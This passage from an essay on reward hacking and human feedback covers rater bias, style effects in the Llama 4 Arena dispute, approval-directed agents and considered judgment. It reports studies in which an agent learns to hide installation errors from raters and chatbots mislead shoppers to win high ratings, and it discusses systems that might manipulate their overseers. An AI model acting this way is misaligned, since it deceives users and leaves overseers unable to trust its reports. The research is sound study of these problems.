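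People's choices were less stable on scenarios with more trade-offs, and somewhat less stable when people took longer to answer. Some people came to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. A developer would want to ignore changes that came from tiredness and follow changes that came from clearer priorities, but can't tell them apart from the record of choices. The study covered at most two weeks, and its participants were laypeople judging imaginary patients, so it too is weak evidence about ratings of poems.

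Random changes of mind make a preference harder to learn, but errors that consistently favour one kind of answer are more dangerous because a system can learn to exploit them. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise that strain could cause this kind of bias. Raters under sustained strain, for instance from reading distressing material, might come to favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. They have no data from preference raters to support this, and the evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling.

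Their arithmetic shows why a large number of raters would not solve the problem. Let p₀ be the usual chance that a rater picks the comforting answer, f the share of ratings that come from strained raters, and δ the amount by which strain raises that chance. The average is then

p = p₀ + fδ.

With p₀ = 0.50, f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, the average is 0.53. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions makes the estimate of 0.53 more precise but does not move it back to 0.50. A reward model that fits this average scores the comforting answer higher by ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12.

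Optimization can enlarge this lead. If λ is the weight of the penalty on drifting from the original model, the odds of the comforting answer in the ideal trained model are e^(0.12/λ) times those in the original. At λ = 0.1, the odds more than triple. These values are illustrative, but the proposal does make testable predictions. One is that raters' preference for validating answers grows with their exposure to distressing content, though only a company with records on individual raters could check this.

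### Length, formatting and tone

The same arithmetic applies to anything that pushes many raters the same way, and haste is a likely example. A rater who skims can quickly see that an answer is long, neatly divided under headings and confidently worded, but needs more time to judge whether it is good. A model can come to exploit this without planning to, because training makes the traits of higher-rated answers more common.

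Votes on a public website give an idea of how much such features count. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena, users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that then ran the site, added style to the Bradley-Terry model used for the rankings:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γz))

Here β is a model's score after the adjustment, z is the difference in a style feature between the two answers, and γ is the weight of that feature. For length, z is based on the difference in token counts divided by their total, so 20 extra tokens count for much more in a 40-token answer than in a 520-token one.

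When all the features were analyzed together, length had a weight of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. If two models are otherwise equal, a difference of one unit in normalized length raises the longer answer's chance of winning from 50 to 56 percent. Adjusting for these features moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

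Arena's *Sentiment Control* later extended the method to emoji and tone, using an AI model to classify the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. This result concerns enthusiasm, but confident wording could win votes too, since a hurried reader can notice certainty more easily than check whether it is justified.

### The Llama 4 dispute

In April 2025 Meta released a model called Llama 4 Maverick. The launch text, quoted in Willison's *Llama 4*, advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users soon noticed that the downloadable model lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the version that had won the votes.

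LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the experimental version consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that it was updating its policies and that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Despite its headline, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that the rules had not specifically forbidden customized models and that Meta had labelled this one experimental.

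Much of the complaint was that Meta had advertised one model with another model's score. The public version ranked below several older models when LMArena tested it. The advertising would have been misleading even if every vote had perfectly expressed what the voter thought.

It is harder to say whether the experimental version gamed the voters. LMArena described it as a model optimized for human preference, which is also what the leaderboard ranks. The Decoder (2025) reports that the model fell from second place to fifth with the style adjustment on, so style explains part of its success. But that would count as gaming only if the voters' clicks did not match their opinion of the answers.

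### Perhaps raters like long answers

Raters may have good reason to prefer longer answers with headings. Headings make an answer easier to use, and a longer answer may contain more of what the user needs. LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational and that, for example, step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. Subtracting the effect of length may therefore also subtract some of the effect of quality.

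Tone can also be what the user asked for. Arena found that very negative answers beat neutral ones 54 percent of the time, probably because some people ask a chatbot to make fun of them. In a poem, style is much of what the reader judges, so adjusting the goldfish poem's score for rhyme, length and mood would leave out most of what there is to like about it.

In May 2026 Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reported that one group of votes favoured whichever answer was on the left. Nobody thinks an answer is better for being on the left, so this effect was clearly an artefact, and Arena added a term for position to its model to absorb it. Mathematically, this is the same correction as the one for length. The regression can estimate how much a feature affects votes, but whether the effect is a bias depends on whether people could reasonably value the feature. Arena does not apply the style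 correction everywhere. When it found in August 2025 that style had different effects on answers to search queries, it made unadjusted scores the default for that leaderboard while it studied those effects.

LMSYS hoped to run randomized trials, which could show whether length itself wins votes. The trials would still leave open whether those votes express what voters think, because people who really like long answers would also vote for them in a trial.

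### Telling liking from an artefact

Better evidence would come from changing the conditions of the rating and seeing whether the preference survives.

The simplest test for position bias is to show a voter the same two answers again in reverse order. If the voter picks the left-hand answer both times, the votes reflect position rather than a preference for either answer. The test can't detect a bias toward longer answers, because swapping the answers doesn't change their length.

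Asking raters to judge the same item again later helps to identify non-attitudes, which are answers given without a real opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of a rater's items, with at least 20 others in between, and estimate that repeating 5 percent would add $250 to a $5,000 project. If a rater makes the same choice again, it probably wasn't a random click. It may still result from skimming, since a rater who skims both times could choose the longer answer twice.

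Giving voters more reading time can test whether they favor longer answers out of haste. Suppose 60 percent of voters prefer the longer of two answers after ten seconds, but only 45 percent do after reading both to the end. The early votes would then have reflected an impression of thoroughness that the full text did not support. If the figure stayed at 60 percent, haste would not explain the preference. But extra time can also change what a person values, so a shift alone does not prove that the first vote misreported the voter's opinion at the time.

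The last test is to ask raters again after they have used the response. Birchtree's *Meta got tricky with LLM benchmarks*, a post on a personal blog, compares arena votes to a cola taste test, where a single sip may not predict what people would choose to drink regularly. Someone who has followed a long set of instructions knows whether the length helped. For a poem, use might mean rereading it a week later or sending it to a friend. These later ratings do more than check the original click, because the person now also knows how things turned out.

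All of these tests compare raters with themselves. Comparing them with one another is a poor substitute, because people can disagree without anyone's rating being in error. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers to prompts about mental health. Their agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is a common minimum for acceptable agreement. In interviews, each described a coherent clinical approach that accounted for their ratings. One put safety first, for example, while another cared more about keeping the person engaged, so averaging their scores could produce a standard that none of them held.

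The published Llama 4 votes don't show whether the model gamed its voters, because each vote records one choice under one set of conditions. If the same voters had still preferred the long answer with the emoticons after reading both answers in full and using them, whichever they saw first, their approval would have been real. Anyone who still called the win a hack would have to argue that the voters' settled opinion was not the right standard.

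## Should the standard be what the rater would approve of on reflection?

Suppose a user agrees tonight to let an assistant read all their messages, but would refuse after a week's thought. One proposal is to define the true reward as considered judgment, meaning what people would judge after adequate information, experience and reflection. Present approval is then a proxy, and a system hacks it by winning approval that people would withdraw on reflection.

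Considered judgment goes further than informed approval, the standard that Sobel's ice-cream test supports. A person can understand two options accurately and still feel torn between them, and reflection is supposed to settle that conflict too. This makes considered judgment more useful for trading privacy against convenience, where a user may know every fact and still have no firm view. It is also harder to defend, because accuracy alone does not determine how the conflict should be resolved.

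### An agent guided by its operator's reflection

In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed building this standard into an AI system. In his design, which *Abstract approval-direction* compares with more familiar ones, the system picks the action a that maximizes

V(a) = the extent to which the operator would consider a to be a good action, upon reflection.

In the more familiar goal-directed system, developers write a utility function that scores outcomes, and the system takes the action it expects to lead to the highest-scoring outcome. An approval-directed assistant chooses among possible next steps rather than aiming for an outcome. It might compare asking for access to the messages with booking the trip without it, and it takes the step the user would rate highest after thinking it over.

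Christiano thought this was safer partly because mistakes would do less damage. A system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error and resist correction, while an approval-directed system with a careless operator merely behaves carelessly. If the operator orders a shutdown when the system believes it could do more good by staying on, a goal-directed system has a motive to disobey, but an approval-directed one shuts down as long as the operator would approve of that. Developers also don't have to settle in advance how a rational agent should treat, say, tiny chances of enormous outcomes, because the operator would reject any repugnant action that a bad theory recommended.

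Judging an action also takes less reflection than judging a whole future. People would have to become far wiser and learn more than humanity now knows to judge a future that might span billions of years, while the operator judging an action needs to know only what the system knows. Christiano gives the example of a choice between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. The operator has to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond given the system's evidence, not which box actually holds it.

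But the design can still be hacked. A system that searches many actions for the highest-rated one may find an action whose description sways whoever reads it. Christiano acknowledges that merely viewing such optimized actions could distort the operator's judgment, and that some researchers consider this fatal.

One researcher who rejects the training methods that Christiano built around the idea has recently tried to defend the idea itself. The argument depends on when the operator judges. Brainwashing the operator is a good plan for a system that aims for future approval, but it scores badly if the operator judges it beforehand, because someone who has not yet been brainwashed does not want to be. People are sometimes motivated in this way. A man who is proud of his honesty may long for praise from a woman he admires, yet refuse to trick her into thinking him honest, because he imagines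 what she would think of the trick.

The researcher does not claim to know how to build this into a machine. No person could inspect every plan a system considers, so a learned model would have to stand in for the operator, and that model could be wrong in the same way as a reward model. The operator would also struggle to judge plans that involve unfamiliar ideas. The arrangement guards against plans to change the operator later, but the system still has to describe its plans, and how it describes them can influence the operator's judgment.

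### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applied a similar idea to humanity as a whole. A powerful AI system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would then act on the wishes they would share.

In the simplest case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B, so his volition, as Yudkowsky uses the word, is for B even though his decision is for A. Harder cases need more extrapolation, and Yudkowsky suggested some rough measures of how far to trust it. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is how much the result contradicts itself, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he did not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain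 the result to Fred as he is now.

The system would need more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons nobody today can understand. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes. The system would also weigh preferences by strength and clarity, so a firm preference held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 percent. In the same essay, Yudkowsky came to doubt that the starting design should include these rules, because they might make its mistakes harder to correct.

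Yudkowsky meant the extrapolation of people's wishes only as a starting point, which those extrapolated wishes could replace with something else. Different starting definitions might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own criterion. He responded "okay. Whatever", provided that people ended up somewhere nice to live. But if every endpoint meets its own criterion, deciding whether one is nice to live in requires a separate standard. Yudkowsky considered appointing a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He also expected any good future to contain something that would horrify people today, so a judge might veto moral progress.

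*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) questions whether humanity has a single hidden volition to extrapolate, and argues that people have detailed moralities particular to their cultures. This matters little for the goldfish poem, where one reader's considered judgment may be enough, but it matters more for the inbox, because other people wrote many of the messages and may have different ideas of what is private.

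### Which way of reflecting counts?

Defining the standard by idealized judgment leads to problems of circularity, indeterminacy and passivity, even for a single user.

The circularity appears when we have to choose how the user should reflect. The user could read widely, talk to friends, or take a drug that makes people agree with whatever they hear. Nobody would count taking the drug as good reflection, but it is hard to explain why. Enoch's challenge applies again here, because on the constitutive view there is no independent verdict for good reflection to match.

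One answer is that reflection counts if the user has full information. But if the facts the user already has don't determine how much privacy should matter, more facts may not either. A being who knew everything would also be so unlike the user that we would need to explain why it should have authority over them.

Another answer is to let the user decide what counts as thinking well. But the user may be undecided about that too, or may choose badly, for instance by consulting only people who already agree with them. Defining the right method as the one the user would choose on reflection is circular, because it assumes we already know what counts as good reflection. Requiring only that users endorse the method after going through it is too weak, because someone brainwashed into caring only about convenience might be grateful for the brainwashing.

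Indeterminacy remains even if everyone agrees on which methods of reflection are acceptable. Two acceptable reflections might differ only in which book the user read first and still reach different conclusions. They might also converge, at least in part. For example, hardly any version of the user would want their messages published, however they reflected.

Passivity concerns the user's role. If the right choice is whatever a wiser self would choose, the user's task is to predict that self. But the wiser self cannot choose by asking what a wiser self would choose. At some point a person has to make a decision that nothing has already settled. Yudkowsky partly accepted this. He thought it unlikely that there was a grand theory of morality to be found, and expected that people would have to reach the answer by making the decision. A user who learned that a year of reflection would leave them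 indifferent to privacy could therefore refuse to be bound by the prediction. Yudkowsky also warned that a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree.

### The same arguments in two orders

Suppose the user considers two arguments about the inbox. The privacy argument is that friends wrote many of the messages in confidence and the company's staff can read them. The convenience argument is that the assistant would save several hours a week, which the user could spend with those friends.

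A positive number means the user leans towards privacy, and a negative number means they lean towards access. The user starts at 0, and each argument has a strength of 3. An argument counts in full unless it goes against the user's current leaning, in which case it counts for a third.

| Order of arguments | After the first | After the second | After going over both again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy, then convenience | +3 | +2 | +4 |
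| Convenience, then privacy | −3 | −2 | −4 |

The last column is the same whichever argument the user reviews first, so both verdicts are stable. More thought about the same material makes each one firmer.

The discount need not be a mistake, since people ordinarily interpret new arguments in light of what they already believe. A user who thinks first about their friends may come to see the inbox as something they hold in trust, and then the saved hours seem a poor reason for opening it. If they think first about the hours, they may see the inbox as a tool and the staff's access as a risk to manage. Removing the discount would not reveal the true verdict, because if both arguments always counted in full, the user would end at 0, with no verdict.

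Suppose an assistant trained on approval presents the convenience argument first, and the user grants it access. It would be odd to say that the assistant faked the user's verdict, because the user has heard both arguments, understood them and stands by the result. An assistant that presented the privacy argument first would have no better claim to have found the user's real view. Whether the user would confirm or withdraw the approval on reflection depends on the order in which they consider the arguments, so there is no single considered judgment that the assistant has violated.

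The numbers are invented, but people's valuations of privacy do depend on such things. *What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) reports a field experiment in which the value people put on their data varied with the order in which they considered different offers. People who started out believing that their data was private by default were also five times as likely to reject cash for it as people who did not. About half of those who started with privacy turned the money down, yet few of those who started without it would give up the same amount to get it. Acquisti and colleagues point out that the two valuations cannot both be the person's true preference.

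Those were quick decisions, and reflection might have made them agree, but studies of professional philosophers give some reason to doubt it. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order of hypothetical moral cases affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers later endorsed, so it can influence the principles a person would use to check a verdict. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), the same researchers made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case or other ways to describe it. This did not reduce the effects of order and wording.

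These results do not prove that longer reflection fails to converge, since a forced delay in a study of trolley problems involves much less reflection than a year spent thinking about one's own life. They do put the burden of proof on anyone who assumes it converges. Experiments in which raters deliberate or see the consequences of an answer can help, but each rater still follows only one path of reflection.

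Keswani and colleagues suggest following the later, better-formed preference. This is sensible when learning leads to a single preference, but the user with the inbox could form either preference equally well.

### When the system supplies the reflection

Reflection needs information and arguments, and an AI system is increasingly likely to provide them. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes using language models to guide users through a dialogue about their values, then using the results to teach an AI agent how to behave. Prompts to consider trade-offs and other perspectives are expected to make users' answers more stable. Those answers may well be better than a hasty click, but their stability isn't evidence that the dialogue was neutral, since both verdicts about the inbox were stable.

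*Constructive Alignment* (2026) includes a test of "reflective endorsement" with a similar weakness. The test judges the whole course of events τ by the preferences θ_T that the person has at the end. The measure D_refl(τ; θ_T) is high if the person would then prefer some readily available change to what happened, and low if they endorse what happened. This catches a system that pleases people now but leaves them with regrets later. Taken alone, however, the test does not distinguish between giving people a course of events they will endorse and turning them into people who endorse what they got, since both can lower D_refl.

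The natural safeguard is to ask whether the user would approve, on reflection, of how the system guided their reflection. This second round of reflection also needs information and arguments. If the system supplies those too, the user needs a third round to check the second, and so on. However many rounds are added, the last one is unchecked, and the system could have steered it.

Approval-direction reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Christiano hoped that developers would improve the system and its overseer together in small steps, with existing AI systems helping people judge the next ones. Real training would have to use short periods of reflection, perhaps a week. He considered it a big open question whether this would leave people well enough informed.

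People have always relied on others for arguments, and few would call a considered judgment worthless just because it drew on a library book. But a library gains nothing from what its readers conclude, whereas training rewards a system when the rater approves. The regress is therefore most serious when the system being judged also supplies the arguments.

### Keeping the system from setting its own standard

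The direct remedy is to isolate reflection from the system. The user could think about the inbox with a friend, or with a different AI system that gains nothing from their answer. The assistant could then no longer choose the order, but the friend would have to choose one too, so the outcome may still depend on it. Isolation also has a drawback where the system has the most information. According to Christiano, judging an action well requires the information the system has, and only the assistant may have information about which messages a booking would require it to open. And if the user has relied on the assistant for months, it may already have influenced the values they bring to the friend.

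Developers could also use several idealizations instead of one. They would predict the user's verdict under many orders and sources of arguments, and treat the results as advice from different versions of the same person. The number of versions grows quickly, since five arguments have 120 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million. Someone also has to combine the advice. Averaging +2 and −2 gives 0, which neither version of the user believes, and the outcome of a vote would depend on which versions the developers include.

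Developers could also treat only agreement among the versions as binding, much as Yudkowsky wanted to act only where people's wishes cohere. Let R be the set of acceptable ways to reflect, and let J_r(π) be the approval that policy π would keep after reflection r. If J_now is present approval, switching from π to π′ is a clear hack when

J_now(π) < J_now(π′), and J_r(π) > J_r(π′) for every r in R.

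This is demanding, because one eccentric path in R is enough to clear a system of the charge. Someone also has to decide which paths belong in R, which again raises the question of which reflections are acceptable. Relaxing "every" to 95 percent would keep a few eccentric paths from deciding the result, but nothing about the user makes 95 the right number.

The rule also doesn't specify what an assistant should do when the versions disagree. Refusing access until they agree favours privacy, just as granting it would favour convenience, so neither default is neutral. Acquisti and colleagues suggest that people who feel they have little privacy value it less, and so give more of it away. The default a developer picks today could therefore help produce the preference that later seems to justify it.

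Another safeguard is to set limits that the outcome of reflection cannot overturn. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* objects that coherent extrapolated volition depends at every level on what people would want. If idealized humanity endorsed some kindly deception, a system built on it would deceive. The paper's minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules would serve as a limit, on the grounds that almost any set of goals needs these to succeed. Extrapolation also presupposes accuracy, since people cannot "know more" by believing falsehoods. The standard would exclude any reflection based on lies about who reads the messages. It would not decide between two honest orders, and it would overrule a person who preferred a comforting falsehood on reflection, for reasons that do not come from that person's own judgment.

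### What is left of the charge

If considered judgment is partly indeterminate, an approval still counts as hacked when every acceptable way of reflecting would lead the user to withdraw it. Suppose the assistant gains access by claiming that no human can read the messages, when the company's staff can. Both versions of the user would withdraw their approval of that answer, because both wanted a true account before deciding, though one would still grant access. The answer is therefore clearly a hack, but the arrangement it led to may not be. If the assistant had also hidden that the company sells the messages to advertisers, both versions would probably cancel the arrangement too.

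The charge of hacking may be much weaker for the goldfish poem. On any acceptable rereading, a reader would reject gibberish that a reward model happened to score highly. But whether they ended up preferring the couplets or the joke about memory might depend on which poem they read first. By this standard, a system that won approval with either poem would not have hacked anything.

The same goes for an assistant that tells the truth and mentions convenience first. Its developers could not accurately claim that the user's approval proves the assistant served the user better than a refusal would have, because a different order would have produced equally firm approval of the refusal. But the user can't accuse the assistant of winning approval that they would withdraw on reflection. If they object that it chose the order to get the answer it was trained to get, they are objecting to how it influenced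 them, which doesn't require establishing what they would really have wanted.

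## Do hindsight, extra information and deliberation improve ratings?

Developers can approximate a user's considered judgment by having raters wait until they know how things turned out, showing them more of what the system did, or having them discuss the question with other people first. These methods correct different errors, but none of them gives developers the verdict a user would reach after every acceptable way of reflecting.

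### Rating after the outcome

A rating given right after a conversation is partly a prediction. A user who gives a thumbs-up to advice to take a job in another city is partly predicting that the move will work out, and the advice can influence that prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that training on immediate ratings therefore rewards a system for creating unrealistic expectations. Its method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, shows evaluators a simulated outcome before asking for a rating.

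Let U be the benefit the user gets after the conversation ends, given what they do and what the world is like. The method rests on a difference between two estimates of U:

- Foresight value = the expected U if the world is as the user believes it to be after the conversation.
- Hindsight value = the expected U if the world is as a separate world model predicts.

In both cases the user acts on their own beliefs. With foresight, those same beliefs also determine how good the action seems.

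Suppose a customer needs an 8K television, and a suitable one is worth 1 to them, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. A chatbot praises a set that has only a 30 percent chance of being 8K, and the customer becomes 95 percent sure that it is and buys it. The foresight value, based on the customer's belief, is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, while the hindsight value, based on the actual chance, is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40. If the world model wrongly put the chance at 45 percent, the hindsight value would be −0.10, which is inaccurate but still worse than buying nothing. The simulation helps despite its errors because the world model doesn't take the sales talk as input, so the chatbot can't raise the estimate by being more persuasive. A chatbot could still learn to recommend products that the world model overrates, so large errors would matter.

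### Shopping, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about what to buy, where to eat and which online course to take. In each task, the chatbot could see three options with their prices and eight features. The customer had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, but had to ask the chatbot which options met it. They scored true utility as 0 if the customer chose nothing, −1 if the chosen option failed the requirement, and otherwise as the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

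The chatbots were two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as the customer, the evaluator and the world model. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task.

In the shopping task, Llama-2-7B trained by reinforcement learning on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71. With simulated hindsight, satisfaction was only 0.41, but true utility was 0.18. True utility was still 0.12 when Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself, which it did less accurately. In the restaurant and course tasks, training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered utility.

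The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with chatbots based on Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5, and those who had bought an item then learned whether it met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The researchers used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

| Result with human shoppers | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
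|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants first rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one often led people to buy the wrong product. They were shopping for assigned requirements and not spending their own money, but false claims about a product are probably no easier to detect in a real shop.

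Hindsight helps raters correct only the errors that the outcome reveals. In one published failure case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight said a $950 model was the only suitable one and did not mention a suitable model at $770. The researchers measured the utility as 770/950, or 0.81. But the customer did get adjustable racks, so a rater who never learned about the cheaper dishwasher would have had no reason to complain.

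All three tasks also had hidden facts and a fixed requirement. Whether a television has 8K resolution does not depend on the customer's approval, so the experiments show that hindsight can correct false beliefs, but not that it improves judgments of taste. The goldfish poem has no hidden facts for a later event to reveal, and a reader who likes it less next week is responding a second time to the same words. With the job advice, a year in the new city will answer the factual questions but not whether the pay was worth the longer hours.

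### When the rater sees only part of the work

Raters can also be wrong about what a system has already done. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF when the rater sees only part of the system's behaviour and rates what they believe happened. Training then favours the behaviour that looks best given what the rater can see.

Their main example is an AI agent that installs software. It first installs drivers for a graphics card and then tries to install a package called CUDA. The rater sees only a log, and the agent can suppress error messages. Take the following values, which fit their model:

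- CUDA installs successfully: 11
- The agent stops after the drivers: 1
- CUDA fails and the log shows it: −4
- CUDA fails and the agent hides the error: −5

The installation succeeds half the time. If the log mentions only the drivers, the rater thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the agent simply stopped and a 10 percent chance that it hid a failure, so the rater values the log at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4.

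| What the agent does | Average value to the rater's eye | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 5.7 | 3.0 |

Training on these ratings teaches the agent to hide errors. The rater's preferences are sound, and the rater would reject the errors on seeing them.

Lang and colleagues proved a result for cases where the same events always produce the same observations. If the policy that looks best is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not look best, then the one that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Deceptive inflation means that the rater overestimates its work more than they would the best policy's. Overjustification means that the rater underestimates its work less than they would the best policy's, but it achieves this by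 performing worse. Scott Emmons, one of the researchers, illustrated both with childhood chores when he spoke to Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child who sweeps dirt under the couch makes the house look cleaner than it is. A child who keeps carrying the broom past the television so that their parents notice does clean the house, but works more slowly and annoys everyone.

Telling raters to be more suspicious works less well than showing them more. If the rater in the example put the chance of a hidden failure at 90 percent, they would rate hiding errors slightly below logging them (3.3 against 3.5). But suppose CUDA installs successfully only 30 percent of the time, so the best policy is to stop after the drivers. The suspicious rater would value the quiet log this produces at −4.4. The agent would then get a better rating by attempting the installation with full logging, even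 though the attempt is actually worth 0.5 and stopping is worth 1.

Developers could instead try to work out what the rater believed and correct for it. In simple tests by Lang and colleagues, this led to the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. The correction can't always work. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had turned error messages off, so ratings based on that log can't show how much the rater minds the messages being off, however many ratings there are.

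The direct remedy is to let raters see the rest, or ask about it. For the assistant with access to a user's inbox, this might mean a record of every message it opened to make a booking. But real logs can run to thousands of lines, and a rater who relies on the system's own summary again sees only part of what happened. Even with full information, the user still has to decide how much the opened messages matter. A reader of the goldfish poem already has the whole text, so there is little left to disclose, though they might care to learn if the system had copied it from someone else.

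### What discussion adds

Organizers of public consultations have long tried to help people weigh arguments as well as learn facts. In deliberative polling, a random sample of people answers a survey, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts and answers the survey again. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) note in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that in earlier studies that tested the parts of this process separately, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all.

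Their own experiment, America in One Room, brought more than 500 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. A control group of 844 answered the same questions without attending. The participants confidentially rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10, and nobody asked them to reach a consensus. Republicans and Democrats started far apart on 26 of the proposals, and after the weekend their averages were significantly closer on 20 of those. Some shifts reached 40 percentage points, while the control group hardly moved. Participants moved to the right on the economy and to the left on the other four topics, so the discussions did not simply favour one side.

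Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed the same people ten months later and found that their changes in policy opinion had mostly reversed. Compared with changes in the control group, the long-term effect seemed to disappear. Yet a year after the event, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. The researchers attribute this difference to greater political engagement, which lasted longer than the changes in policy opinion.

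They do not think the reversal undermines the poll, which is meant to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. Afterwards, memories fade and people return to their usual company and news. That is a reasonable reply, but it means that a later judgment can be less considered than an earlier one. A developer who surveyed these voters in July 2020 and treated the answers as the more mature verdict would have been recording what the voters thought after forgetting much of the discussion.

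### Agreement is a poor test

People can come to agree more without deliberating, so greater agreement after deliberation may not mean that it brought them closer to a correct answer. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) studied two large online deliberative polls, one of them about generative AI, with 6,342 and 1,529 people. The control groups, who only answered the survey twice, consistently converged. Among people who deliberated, disagreement fell on some issues and rose on others.

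Goyal and colleagues also measured whether the order of people's ratings changed. Suppose three people rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8. If they later give 4, 5 and 6, they have moved closer together but kept their order. If they instead give 6, 5 and 4, they are just as close together, but the former opponent is now the strongest supporter. Kendall's rank correlation distinguishes the two cases because it is 1 when everyone keeps their place and lower when people swap. It was lower among deliberators than among controls on 97 percent of questions in one poll and 93 percent in the other. This suggests that people were reconsidering the issue and not just moving toward the average, though it isn't evidence that their new opinions were better.

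A third event, with 617 people in 116 groups, offers some evidence about why opinions moved. Groups shifted toward the side that received more spoken support, and so did members who had said nothing on the topic. The link was stronger when speakers gave reasons for their views, but not when they brought up new points. These are correlations, but they suggest that the outcome depends on who is in the group. A user who discussed the inbox with people who mostly valued convenience might reach a different verdict than if they had cared more about privacy, much as the order of the two arguments could change the result.

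Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reported that chatbot users and non-users generally moved closer together in their views on how chatbots should behave. They had differed widely on whether chatbots may be offensive, for instance. People may have good reason to seek common ground on a shared rule like this, but other people's agreement matters much less for one person's poem.

The nearest evidence on taste comes from an exercise described in *The urban right to AI* (2026), in which 12 people rated 20 street images on four criteria. The paper reports that agreement was higher under group discussion on all four, and consistently higher for aesthetics than for inclusivity. In similar discussions described in *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026), people sometimes reinterpreted a criterion, noticed different details or revised their earlier scores. Noticing a detail is the kind of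 improvement Hume meant when he praised a delicate taste. But people in a group may also defer to whoever speaks confidently, and we can't tell from an exercise with 12 raters how much of the agreement came from noticing details and how much from deference.

### Deliberating with a machine

Group discussions are expensive, so developers might prefer to have an AI system prompt reflection. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,173 people to one of three activities before they discussed a policy in groups of three. Some spent seven minutes with a chatbot instructed to stay neutral and ask about their reasoning. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

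A language model scored the quality of the discussions on things like giving reasons and respecting counterarguments. Scores were 0.31 standard deviations higher after the chatbot sessions than after the video, and 0.27 higher than after the written exercise. A group can score well on this measure and still reach a poor conclusion. People who had used the chatbot tended to change their opinions after reflecting, whereas people in the other conditions tended to change theirs after the group discussion. The earlier change could reflect either the participants' own thinking or subtle steering by the chatbot's questions.

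Steering is easier to see when a chatbot takes a side. In an experiment with 83 people, *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found that 59 percent changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always opposed them, compared with 31 percent after talking to a balanced one. This suggests that a change of mind isn't a reliable sign of reflection, because it can also come from one-sided pressure.

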